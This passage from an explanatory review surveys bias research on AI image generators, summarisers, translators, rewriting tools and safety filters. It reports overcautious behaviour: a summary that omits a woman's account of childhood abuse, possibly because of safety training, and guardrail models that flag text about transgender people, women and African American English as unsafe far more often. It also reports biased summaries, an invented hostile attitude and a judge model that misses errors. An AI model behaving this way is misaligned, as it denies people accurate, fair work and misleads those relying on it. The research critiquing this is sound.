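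Balestri also measured skin tone, which didn't always match the race labels. The software classified nearly all the people in Nano Banana's pictures as white, yet their skin tones were darker and more varied than those in GPT Image 1.5's pictures. Skin tone is also an imperfect measure, because lighting and blusher change the colour of skin in a picture.

More varied images aren't always more accurate. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares generated images with US census data. The researchers used 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 images for each. Of the three models tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced the widest range of skin tones but differed most from the census overall. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than the others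 did. The study used fast, cheap versions of each model, so the results may not hold for the best ones. Still, the method suits prompts like "a person from Atlanta", where it would be unrealistic to show the same group every time or all groups equally often.

### Varied faces in stereotyped scenes

All these tests count kinds of people, so they miss stereotypes in clothes, settings and poses. In the small ChatGPT test that Mind the Product published, ChatGPT responded to a plain request for a janitor with a Latino man mopping a corridor beside a warning sign in English and Spanish. When told to avoid stereotypes, it drew a Latina woman in the same uniform, mopping a similar corridor with her head down, beside a sign only in English. Counting women would show an improvement, but the second picture still links Latin American people with cleaning. For 10 of the 11 jobs, the person's apparent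 age changed by less than a decade, so senior jobs still went to older people.

Generators can also draw some groups less favourably than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) analysed 51,300 faces from 27 generators, including recent ones. Each prompt specified a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, but did not mention looks. Three programs that predict how attractive people will find a face all gave the lowest average scores to faces from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people.

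The programs that rated the faces for beauty could be biased, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. One program's scores for white and Black people differed by 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. The generators therefore seem to add to whatever bias the programs have, and ensuring that a tenth of all pictures showed Nigerians would not have fixed this. The programs agree only moderately with human ratings, so the ranking reflects conventional standards of beauty more than how a particular viewer would judge the faces.

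Accuracy in historical scenes depends on objects and style as well as people. *Synthetic History* (2025) introduced a set of 30,000 pictures of everyday activities in different periods. It tests for modern objects in older scenes and for the visual style a model associates with each era. It also compares the people shown with a language model's estimate of who would plausibly have been there, so it will penalise an accurate picture if that estimate is wrong.

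Images of living cultures need the same attention to detail. In Nigeria, for example, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa weddings differ in dress and ceremony, and many couples also marry in a church or mosque. A generator that always draws the same outfits for a Nigerian wedding would give a false idea of the country, even if those outfits are Nigerian. A face classifier would not detect this problem, because it only checks whether the guests look Black.

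The system could also retrieve details of what people wear and do at a particular kind of wedding and add them to the image prompt. If the user hasn't said which kind, it could ask or vary the ceremony between pictures. People who know the ceremonies should check the results, because software trained on similar pictures may accept the generator's clichés.

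## Summarising and translating texts about people

The source text for a summary or translation determines many details that an open request leaves to the designer. For example, if an article calls a surgeon "she", nobody has to choose the surgeon's gender. But a system can still misrepresent people through what it selects from the source and how it words the result, even when the source supports every sentence.

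In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had AI models summarise two versions of the same care records, one about a man and one about a woman. Gemma, a Google model, described an 84-year-old Mr Smith as living alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same record was about Mrs Smith, it wrote that she lived alone and, despite her limitations, was independent and could manage her personal care.

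A record could support both descriptions, because someone with poor mobility may still wash and dress without help. A program that checked each statement against the record would then pass both summaries. But a manager deciding who needs a carer first would probably choose Mr Smith.

Wording can have the same effect even when the summaries cover the same facts. In another pair, Gemma wrote that a man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but that a woman had a fall and "subsequent health complications". The second version is true but much less precise. If a system regularly describes women less precisely, it produces a discriminatory discourse pattern even if every sentence is true.

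### One care record, two genders

The records came from a London local authority and were about older people receiving care. Llama 3 wrote a version of each record with the person's gender changed. Rickman removed records that wouldn't make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences didn't match in length. Gemma, Llama 3 and two models from 2019 then summarised the remaining 617 pairs under six different length limits.

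The table shows how often some words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

Gemma often began the women's summaries by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", which is why "text" is so common in them, whereas it began the men's by describing the person. It also used about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems when the person was a man.

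To check whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men, Rickman searched all four models' summaries for any of 54 medical terms that were missing from the source text. The search found only 18 cases, so most of the difference between the men's and women's summaries came from omitting or softening facts about women.

Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. Care services go to the people who need them most, so the more positive summaries are the harmful ones in this case. An auditor who looked only at tone might wrongly conclude that the model was biased against men.

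Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, so a summariser can avoid such differences. Both models tested are small and date from 2024, and newer versions may behave differently. The study didn't test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading the two kinds of summary.

### Life stories in five to seven sentences

A life story gives a summariser far more to choose from than a care record. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews with Black and white Americans from a long-running study of adulthood. The interviewees described their lives as if they were chapters of a book, and the transcripts of these accounts averaged about 3,500 words, including the interviewer's questions.

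Privacy rules prevented the researchers from using commercial systems for the interviews, so they ran three small open models, two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, on their own machines. They prompted each model for a summary of five to seven sentences about how the interviewee finds meaning in life, followed by a list of the interviewee's core values. Each model summarised each interview five times, then did so again with a sentence added to the prompt giving the interviewee's race and gender, for example that the interviewee was a Black woman.

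Two of the summaries seriously misrepresented the people they described. One man described early success at school and then a descent into addiction, which he connected with his family. The summary left out the success, which led to the false claim that his entire life had revolved around addiction. In the other case, a Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with little positive contact with white people. The summary called this "hatred for white people", an attitude the interviewee never expressed.

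To look for patterns across all the interviews, the researchers compared each summary with its source in wording, emotion and themes.

The summaries reused the interviewees' own words to about the same extent for every group, but a measure of similarity in meaning showed gaps. Qwen's summaries of Black men were further from their sources than its summaries of anyone else. The smaller Llama's summaries were closer to their sources for white men than for Black men and women, and the larger Llama's were closer for white men than for white women.

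For emotion, the researchers scored the words in each text with standard dictionaries and calculated the relative change from interview to summary:

change = 2(*s* − *d*)/(|*s*| + |*d*|)

Here *s* is the average score of the summaries and *d* is the interview's score. If words about work made up 2% of an interview and 3% of its summaries, the change would be 2 × 1/5, or 0.4. Summaries made white men's stories more positive and raised their apparent competence the most. For Black men, all three models raised warmth, and the two Llama models raised "dominance", a measure of power and control. The summaries also emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women.

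Some of these differences may reflect the stories themselves, because the groups had lived different lives. For instance, the models listed faith as a core value more often for Black interviewees, 71% of whom had described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26% of white interviewees.

Comparing the two prompts avoids this problem because the interview stays the same and only the sentence about race and gender is added. With that sentence, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among the values of Black men. The larger Llama listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and the smaller one listed perseverance less often for Black women. A designer should therefore leave such a label out of the prompt unless the summary needs it. If the person's race matters to the story, it will normally come up in the interview.

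### What the psychologists noticed

Three psychology students, one of them a doctoral student, read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. All three used these interviews in their own research.

| Readers' ratings | Llama, 3 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from 1 to 4 | 2.71 | 3.12 | 2.71 |
| Summaries with a gender stereotype | 17% | 21% | 23% |
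| Summaries with a racial stereotype | 4% | 10% | 10% |

All the racial stereotypes the researchers found were in summaries of Black interviewees. Gender stereotypes were more common in summaries of men. For the larger Llama, the figures were 33% for men and 8% for women. The researchers had expected the opposite, but this result fits their other evidence that the models altered men's emotional expression the most.

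In their written comments, readers mentioned omissions most often. Every summary of one interview left out a brother's death, and another summary reported a father's murder in a flat tone. One woman had spoken at length about being molested as a child, one of the most important events in her account, but the summary didn't mention it. The researchers suggest that safety training meant to protect readers may have taught the model to avoid the subject.

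Subbiah and colleagues also conclude that larger models may be more biased, but their evidence for this is very weak. They compared a model of 3 billion parameters with models of 7 and 8 billion, all tiny by current standards. With eight interviews, the gaps in the table amount to half an interview or less. The larger Llama was also the most accurate of the three models.

The readers didn't always agree with the software either. Summaries made Black men seem warmer according to the automatic measure, but the readers thought that both Llama models described Black interviewees less warmly than white ones. The researchers acknowledge that many of the measured shifts were small. The study is better evidence that such distortions occur than of how common they are.

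### Why news summaries looked fairer

Gender seems to have very little effect on whom automatic summarisers mention in news summaries. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, took 683 news articles and made 20 versions of each by changing first names, pronouns and titles, so that half the people in every version were men and half were women. For each of seven summarisers, they then compared the odds of mentioning a man with the odds of mentioning a woman. A score of 0 means equal odds. The worst score was 0.04, which a system would get if it mentioned 50% of the men and 49% of the women.

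When the researchers told one model to focus on women, its score rose to 0.71, which shows that the test can detect bias. Results for names typical of Black and white Americans were similar, except that one older model mentioned people with typically Black names somewhat more often.

The models showed bias in the people they added to their summaries. One version of Llama 2 added 545 men and 35 women who weren't in the articles. Many were real figures connected with the original events, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, whose name the model supplied from its training even though the researchers had replaced it in the text. BART, an older summariser, added "first woman" or "first female" to summaries of stories about appointments 23 times, and "first man" only once.

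In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) repeated these measurements on eight newer models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Bias in whom the models mentioned was still low, with scores between 0.007 and 0.088. Claude 4 had the worst possible score for invented people, 0.5, meaning they were all of one gender. However, a single invented name could produce this score, because it doesn't depend on how many people a model invents.

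These results are compatible with Rickman's because the two studies measured different things. Mrs Smith appears in every summary of her own care record, so Gemma would get a perfect score for mentioning her, even if its summaries played down her needs. When Steen and Markert compared the wording of summaries, they found differences between all-male and all-female versions of an article, even after they hid names and pronouns. The differences were clear in the older summarisers and small in Llama 2.

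Stereotypes have much more room to influence a summary of a life story than a summary of a news article. News articles usually put the main facts first, so a summariser can do well by following the opening paragraphs. A life story has no such opening, and a prompt that asks how someone finds meaning in life requires the summariser to interpret the story.

News is unbalanced before anyone summarises it. In two large collections of articles, 62% and 74% of gendered words were male. Steen and Markert argue that a summary should keep the balance of its source, and they show that a test requiring equal numbers can favour a sexist program. They deliberately built such a program, which picked sentences about men from sports stories and sentences about women from family stories. On one collection it scored 0.02 on a test of this kind, where lower is better, while a program that picked sentences at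 random scored 0.15.

### Gender the source gives, and gender it doesn't

A summary can get a person's gender wrong by contradicting the source or by guessing. In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) counted gender mistakes, such as "he" for someone the source identifies as a woman, separately from gender assumptions, such as "he" for someone whose gender the source never indicates.

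The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, wrote instructions for avoiding both errors in 42 languages and dialects. They started from a style guide for each language, asked ten native speakers how much they agreed with it, and revised the instructions in response. The instructions, which they call guardrails, are text in the prompt.

For the test, GPT-4o wrote 20 meeting transcripts per language, and native speakers corrected them. GPT-4o then summarised the corrected transcripts with and without the guardrail. In 27 of the languages, three native speakers judged the summaries.

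| Average over the languages judged | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

This is a large improvement for a few lines of text, whereas general instructions to be unbiased work poorly. A likely reason is that a guardrail specifies what to write in a particular situation, such as which neutral nouns to use when nobody has stated a gender.

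Assumptions fell in 96% of the languages, but mistakes fell in only 54% and rose slightly in some, including Spanish and Russian. To avoid a mistake, the model has to keep track of who is who through a whole meeting, and a rule about wording doesn't help much with that. Small changes in a single language mean little, though, because with 20 transcripts per language, one summary changes the result by five percentage points.

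GPT-4o also served as a judge, but its ratings showed improvements in languages where people had found more mistakes, so a company that relied on them would have missed the problem. Its agreement with the human judges on gender mistakes was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A system can also easily score well on avoiding assumptions by using neutral wording for everybody. That would erase the gender of people who had stated it, so a tester should count those losses too.

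### The argument over German

Native speakers agreed least with the style guides for languages in which neutral forms are new or disputed. Average agreement was 4.2 out of 5, but 3.4 for Hebrew and 3.7 for German as used in Germany.

The German plural *Kollegen* (colleagues) is grammatically masculine and can mean either a group of men or a mixed group. Some writers therefore use *Kolleg\*innen*, with an asterisk before the feminine ending, to show that they mean people of any gender. Supporters see the masculine form as part of a sexism built into the language. Opponents in the survey replied that the main authority on German spelling hasn't accepted the asterisk. People had similar doubts about other languages, and a Croatian speaker compared the changes to fitting a jet engine to a Harley-Davidson. Speakers of Welsh, Norwegian and Vietnamese, however, thought neutral wording was simple.

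The revised German guardrail makes ordinary neutral words, such as *Team* or *Personen* (persons), the default and allows the asterisk only if the user has already used one. This is a sensible compromise for summaries, because adding an asterisk when a speaker said *Kollegen* would make the speaker appear to take a side in a political argument, and removing one that a writer had chosen would make the writer appear to take the opposite side. Direct quotations should keep the form the person used.

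### Translating "o bir doktor"

Showing both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor", as Google Translate does, works well for a single Turkish sentence such as *o bir doktor*. The pair still leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman, so "they are a doctor" could be a third option.

The method doesn't scale to long documents, because a report that mentions ten people of unstated gender would have 1,024 possible combinations of "he" and "she". A better design would ask about each person once and use the answer throughout. If nobody can answer, the translator can repeat the job title or use "they", although some readers will think "they" means several people or is the person's chosen pronoun.

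Turkish writers can still state a person's gender. *Kadın doktor* means "woman doctor", and a translation that avoided "she" would lose that information.

Translating into Turkish creates the opposite problem. The sentence about Ngozi Eze would lose the word "her", and many Turkish readers wouldn't know from the name that she is a woman. A translator could call her a *kadın cerrah* (woman surgeon) once, because her gender may help explain why patients kept asking for "the real doctor". In a routine staffing notice, the same addition would suggest that women surgeons are unusual.

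Even when the source states a gender, models translate it less accurately if it goes against a stereotype. Mekky and colleagues measured this accuracy gap in translations from English into seven languages. It ranged from 12 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini in Spanish and Russian to 57 for a small Llama model in Arabic. For GPT-4.1 it was between 22 and 27 points. Editing a model's weights can narrow the gap but has the side effects already described.

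### When the source itself is demeaning

A faithful summary of a demeaning document can pass the insult on to new readers. Researchers have studied this most closely in medical notes, because doctors act on what earlier doctors wrote.

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fictional notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They wrote a neutral version of each note, then replaced up to 21 phrases with ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Test results and vital signs stayed the same.

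All nine models recommended less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising phrase could change the recommendation, and more phrases had a larger effect. Longer reasoning reduced the effect somewhat. Asking the models to rewrite the note in neutral language first helped less, perhaps because they failed to recognise many of the phrases that influenced them.

Some of the paired phrases differ in information as well as tone. In one version, a patient is "narcotic dependent" and often in the emergency department, while in the neutral version he has eight to ten pain crises a year that typically require opioids. In another pair, "poor effort" in a movement test becomes movement "limited by discomfort", which is a different explanation of the same result. Part of the effect may therefore come from the different information. A summariser also can't just replace negative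 words with neutral ones, because a note that contains only "poor effort" doesn't show whether the patient was in pain.

AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, could spread or reduce stigmatising language. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions clinicians signed. At least one of 251 listed stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions. Clinicians added a listed term in 5,453 sections and removed one in 3,307.

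The matches found in a fifth of the drafts weren't necessarily insults to patients. More than half were the words "control" or "believes", and "control" has many harmless medical uses, as in "blood pressure control". The word clinicians added most often was "states", which may only attribute a remark to the patient, but they also added a few plainly judgemental terms, such as "unreliable" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unclear medical history). The researchers had no recordings to compare with the drafts, so they can't tell whether a scribe repeated a phrase from the conversation or introduced it.

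*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that once such a term is in a record, staff can copy it into later notes. Neither of the two 2026 studies measured how often an AI summary repeats stigmatising language from an existing note. Researchers could measure this with the rating form for clinical summaries from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). Raters record separately whether the original note contains such language and whether the summary does. Comparing the two answers would show whether a system tends to copy, remove or add it.

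### Reproduce, attribute, annotate or replace

Suppose a nurse's note reads, "Mr Bell claims he can't get to the pharmacy. Noncompliant with heart medication." A summariser has four options.

| Choice | Result | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Mr Bell "claims he can't get to the pharmacy" and is "noncompliant" | Someone investigating how staff write about patients | Passes on the nurse's doubt to readers who only need the medical facts |
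| Attribute | The nurse called Mr Bell noncompliant; he said he couldn't get to the pharmacy | Someone who has to weigh the nurse's opinion | Keeps the label in circulation |
| Annotate | The original words, with a comment that the note gives no reason for doubting him | Archives and audits | The comment may itself be wrong |
| Replace | Mr Bell hasn't taken his heart medication as prescribed and says he can't get to the pharmacy | The next doctor or nurse | Hides the fact that staff doubted him |

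For everyday care, replacing the nurse's wording is usually best, as long as staff can still open the original. If Mr Bell complains about his treatment, the investigator will need the nurse's exact words.

Attribution requires more care here than in the article about Eze, where quotation marks showed that the insult came from the patients. In a medical note, quotation marks around a patient's words can suggest that the writer doesn't believe them, and the rating form lists such quotations as stigmatising, along with "claims" and "insists". But without attribution, the summary would present Mr Bell's explanation as something the nurse had confirmed. A plain "says" avoids both problems, as long as the system uses it for every patient.

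Replacements for stigmatising terms should also be as precise as the source. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* recommends "substance use disorder" over "substance abuser", a term that has led clinicians to view patients more negatively. But the recommended term is a diagnosis, so if the note records only that someone uses cocaine, the summary should say that.

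A summary should also take account of who is speaking. *From Context to Care* argues that software for detecting stigma must consider context and the different ways clinicians, patients and communities use words. If a patient calls herself an addict, a summary that quotes her should keep the word she chose.

Summaries and translations of historical documents need to reproduce and annotate more of the original wording, because the old language is often part of the evidence. In the 1910 US census, officials recorded some people as "mulatto", usually judging by appearance. A summary that changed this to "mixed-race" would present an official's judgement as a fact about the person's ancestry, and a historian searching for the original term would not find the entry. "Recorded as 'mulatto' in the 1910 census" keeps the information and shows where the word came from.

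Some words have also become more offensive over time. Martin Luther King used "Negro" as an ordinary, respectful term. A summary of his speeches can use "Black Americans" when paraphrasing him, but it shouldn't change his words when quoting him. A translator has to judge how a word sounded when the author used it, since a modern slur could make a neutral letter from the 1930s seem hateful, and a polite modern term could hide the writer's contempt.

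How much detail to give about a slur depends on the reader. Suppose an employee complains that her manager called her a racial slur. A lawyer on the case needs the exact word, but for most readers "used a racial slur" is enough. "The manager insulted her" would also be true, but it would leave out that the complaint was about race.

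## Rewriting and filtering text without erasing the people in it

An editing tool changes a writer's own words, whereas a summary or translation is a new text. Those words can show where the writer comes from and how much respect they want to show. An office worker in Delhi might write, "Kindly do the needful and revert back." Many AI systems would change this to something like "Please complete the task and respond," which keeps the request but removes the Indian phrasing and much of the respectful tone.

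To see why this happens, suppose a program scores each possible rewrite on how close it is in meaning to the original and how professional it sounds. Replacing "kindly" with "please" barely affects the meaning score, but it raises the professionalism score if the program learned what professional writing looks like mainly from American texts. The program therefore chooses "please", even though nobody asked it to remove the Indian English. Language models don't add up scores like this, but an instruction to keep the meaning and sound professional pushes them toward the same choice.

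Filters for offensive language can make a related mistake by learning to treat words like "gay" or "Muslim" as warning signs in themselves. They learn from examples that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and the toxic ones often contain these words because so much abuse targets minorities.

### When the AI writes the first draft

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language. In the emails, participants asked a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. They wrote the first unaided. For each of the others, they could call up an AI draft and edit it. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic, a style that researchers associate with Japan.

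The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar expressions per 100 words. In the unaided emails, Japanese participants used more of them than American participants did. The table shows how the count changed when people had a draft.

| Writers | Direct draft | Apologetic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' writing changed most when the draft clashed with their usual style. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive. A simpler explanation is that, on average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The emails therefore had the draft's style, and the change mostly measures how far that style was from the writer's own.

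Their statistical model supports this reading. For every extra polite expression per 100 words in someone's unaided email, the change from that email to the one written with a draft was lower by 0.93. So if two people differed by one expression per 100 words when they wrote alone, they differed by only about 0.07 when they used the same draft. Some of the original difference would have disappeared even without the draft, because one short email is a rough guide to a person's style and each email had a different purpose.

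Everyday drafts would probably change people's style less, since the researchers chose drafts that differed as much as possible. Models also used more of these expressions when prompted in Japanese (10.5 per 100 words) than in English (7.8). The analysis left out anyone who hadn't called up both drafts, which excluded 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Some of those Americans said they wanted to write what they really felt.

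### Suggestions while people type

Autocomplete gives people more control, because they can ignore each suggestion. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

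The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants turned down most suggestions, but an average of 53% of the text in the Indians' essays still came from the AI, compared with 42% for the Americans. The average similarity in meaning between Indian and American texts, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Texts from the same country also became more alike, so part of this rise reflects writing becoming more similar in general. But the suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing. Both effects were small.

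The leave requests are the best evidence of a change in style, because they don't mention dishes or festivals. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer as Indian or American for 82.9% of the emails written without AI. Its accuracy fell to 60.0% for emails written with AI suggestions, where guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55%. The test was small, with 53 unaided emails and 65 assisted ones. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the result, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount for Indians and Americans.

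The essays about Diwali suggest the kind of detail that can get lost. One participant who wrote unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps but called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", a description that would also fit Christmas. Because they were different people, we can't tell what the second would have written without suggestions.

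### When writers want to sound standard

The suggestions also saved time, about 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Many people who write in a second language want this help, and some want to sound like native speakers.

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to read a computer science paper's abstract and identify which of eight languages or national varieties of English its authors grew up with. One classifier scored 0.73 out of 1 on papers published up to 2015, 0.64 on those from 2016 to 2022 and 0.62 on those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, in the years when machine translation became fluent. The later fall is too small to be sure of.

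AI rewriting had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the score dropped from 0.73 to 0.46. The classifier recognised 56% of the British abstracts as British before rewriting, but only 11% afterwards. Rewriting can therefore remove native speakers' variety of English as well. These figures are approximate because the researchers estimated the writers' backgrounds from the writers' names and workplaces.

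Whether such a loss is harmful depends on the writer and the reader. A reviewer who can't tell that an author grew up in Korea can't hold it against her. A colleague in Ohio may not know that "revert back" can mean "reply", so changing it makes an email to them clearer. But if the reader is a senior colleague in Delhi, the same edit may make the writer seem curt. An editing tool can't determine this from the sentence alone, so it should offer correction and restyling as separate choices and show each change. Sakai and colleagues warn that a tool that automatically adapts to a user's culture could guess wrongly or stereotype the user. A person's earlier emails are a safer guide to how they want to write than their name or location.

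### How much a rewrite erases

Similarity in meaning can't show whether a rewrite has erased someone's way of speaking. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, therefore measure the two things separately. They compiled a list of 108 markers, which are expressions and constructions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, and defined

identity erasure rate = (*M*original − *M*output)/*M*original

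Here *M* is the number of markers in a text. The sentence from Delhi contains three: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If a rewrite keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67.

Their semantic preservation score compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the original, **e**₁, and of the rewrite, **e**₂:

semantic preservation score = (**e**₁ · **e**₂)/(‖**e**₁‖ ‖**e**₂‖)

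This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

The researchers gave 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts to five open models, each with three different prompts. When the prompt asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models erased 71.5% of politeness markers, such as "kindly" and "Respected sir". They erased 56.3% of grammatical markers, such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary, such as "prepone", which means to bring forward. Politeness markers were probably erased most often because they have more to do with the relationship between two people than with the task.

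Under the "professional" prompt, the models erased 53.1% of all markers across the three kinds. The study's headline erasure rate is only 10.3%, which is an average of the rates for each text over all three prompts. The researchers say that every text they selected had at least one marker and that they excluded texts without any from the rate. But they found only 624 markers in 1,490 texts, and their statistical tests appear to include every text, so the 10.3% rate probably includes hundreds of texts that had nothing to erase and were counted as perfectly preserved. It also doesn't match the published averages for the three prompts, which give 9.7%. For someone who writes in one of these varieties, 53.1% is the more relevant figure.

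### Is there a trade-off with meaning?

Navneet and colleagues found that asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" lowered the average erasure rate from 11.6% to 8.2%, a relative reduction of 29%. The score for meaning rose slightly, from 0.742 to 0.755. But a third prompt, which asked only for better clarity and grammar, lowered the erasure rate to 9.3%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from no longer asking for "professional" text.

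The researchers conclude that the trade-off between cultural identity and clarity is a myth. Their comparison of prompts supports this, but their comparison of models doesn't. Across the five models, those that preserved meaning better also erased more. Mistral-7B had the highest score for meaning (0.857) and the highest erasure rate (20.5%), Qwen3-8B had the lowest of both (0.589 and 3.5%), and the other three ranked in the same order on both measures. A company that chose the model with the best score for meaning would therefore also choose the one that erased the most.

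This may not be a real trade-off either. A similarity score of 0.589 is low for a light edit, possibly because some models added comments that quoted the original. The quotations would keep the markers in the output, and the extra text would lower the score. Reading a sample of the outputs would show whether this happened. All five models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

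### Making a model keep the writer's words

A prompt can preserve a word but lose what it conveys, which Navneet and colleagues call false preservation. In their example, the output keeps "Kindly" but reduces it from a sign of respect for rank to general politeness. With the preservation prompt, the share of such cases in Mistral-7B's output rose from 8% to 23%. The erasure rate misses these cases because it depends only on whether the word is present. The category is hard to apply because the words in the researchers' example are identical before and after the rewrite. Speakers of Indian English could say whether the tone had changed, but none judged the rewrites.

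The researchers also tried two methods that don't depend on the model following an instruction. One, a copy constraint, marks certain words in the original and makes the program carry them over while it generates the new text. In a trial on 200 texts, this reduced erasure by 47% and changed the meaning score by less than 2%. A strict constraint would have kept every marked word, so this one must have allowed exceptions.

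The other method, reranking, generates five rewrites and picks the one with the highest value of

semantic preservation score − 0.3 × identity erasure rate

Reranking scores each rewrite for meaning, subtracts a penalty for erased markers, and picks the rewrite with the highest result. Suppose rewrite A scores 0.90 for meaning but erases two of three markers, while rewrite B scores 0.80 and erases none. A's penalty of 0.20 lowers its score to 0.70, so B is chosen. A third rewrite that kept every marker but scored only 0.65 for meaning would rank below both. Reranking reduced erasure by 31%, but it can't help if all five candidate rewrites drop a marker such as "kindly".

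Both methods need a list of markers, and a list can't show what the writer wants. Someone who wrote "discuss about" may regard it as normal English or as a mistake to correct. The writer should be able to choose which phrases must stay and which can be changed.

The same problem arises when a model continues text written in African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room", even when the user had been writing in the dialect. Grammatical features triggered the preference most strongly. Steering the models, which means adjusting their internal values as they generate text, changed the preference more than prompting or further training did. Steering is useful when a tool completes the user's own sentence. But a chatbot that answered in the dialect might seem to be imitating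 the user, so a preference for standard English isn't always a fault.

### What filters take out

Researchers noticed early on that making a model less toxic could make it worse at minority dialects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One method, which used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model as it generated text, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

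For African American English, the factor was 2.2, only slightly higher than for white-aligned English. But GPT-2 was already about three times worse on the dialect before detoxification, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. At the highest setting of another method, perplexity was almost 400 times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. People who compared the outputs also found that detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in the dialect.

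The training examples caused this. They linked the names of minorities with abuse, and they included harmless African American English that people unfamiliar with the dialect had labelled toxic. A model that learned from these examples to avoid toxicity also learned to avoid the names and the dialect.

GPT-2 is obsolete, but newer systems still show signs of the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that training data filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American language, and that the reward models used in later training tend to give it lower scores. Developers may therefore discourage the dialect twice before any filter checks the finished output.

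In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters and three guardrail models on sentences from web pages. The guardrail models are separate classifiers that check prompts and answers. The table shows the share of sentences that each guardrail model classified as unsafe.

| People mentioned | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
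|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Cisgender (not transgender) | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |

These rates are so high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged, so they don't show how often the guardrails would block ordinary text. The sentences about different groups also differed in content. A simple list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, so the guardrails may have been reacting partly to sexual content. The same caution applies to the study's most striking result, that Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans. The word list flagged 99.3% of them, which suggests that they came from an unusual set of web pages. Counterfactual pairs, such as the same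 sentence about a transgender nurse and a cisgender one, would show whether the guardrails react to the group mentioned or to the rest of the sentence.

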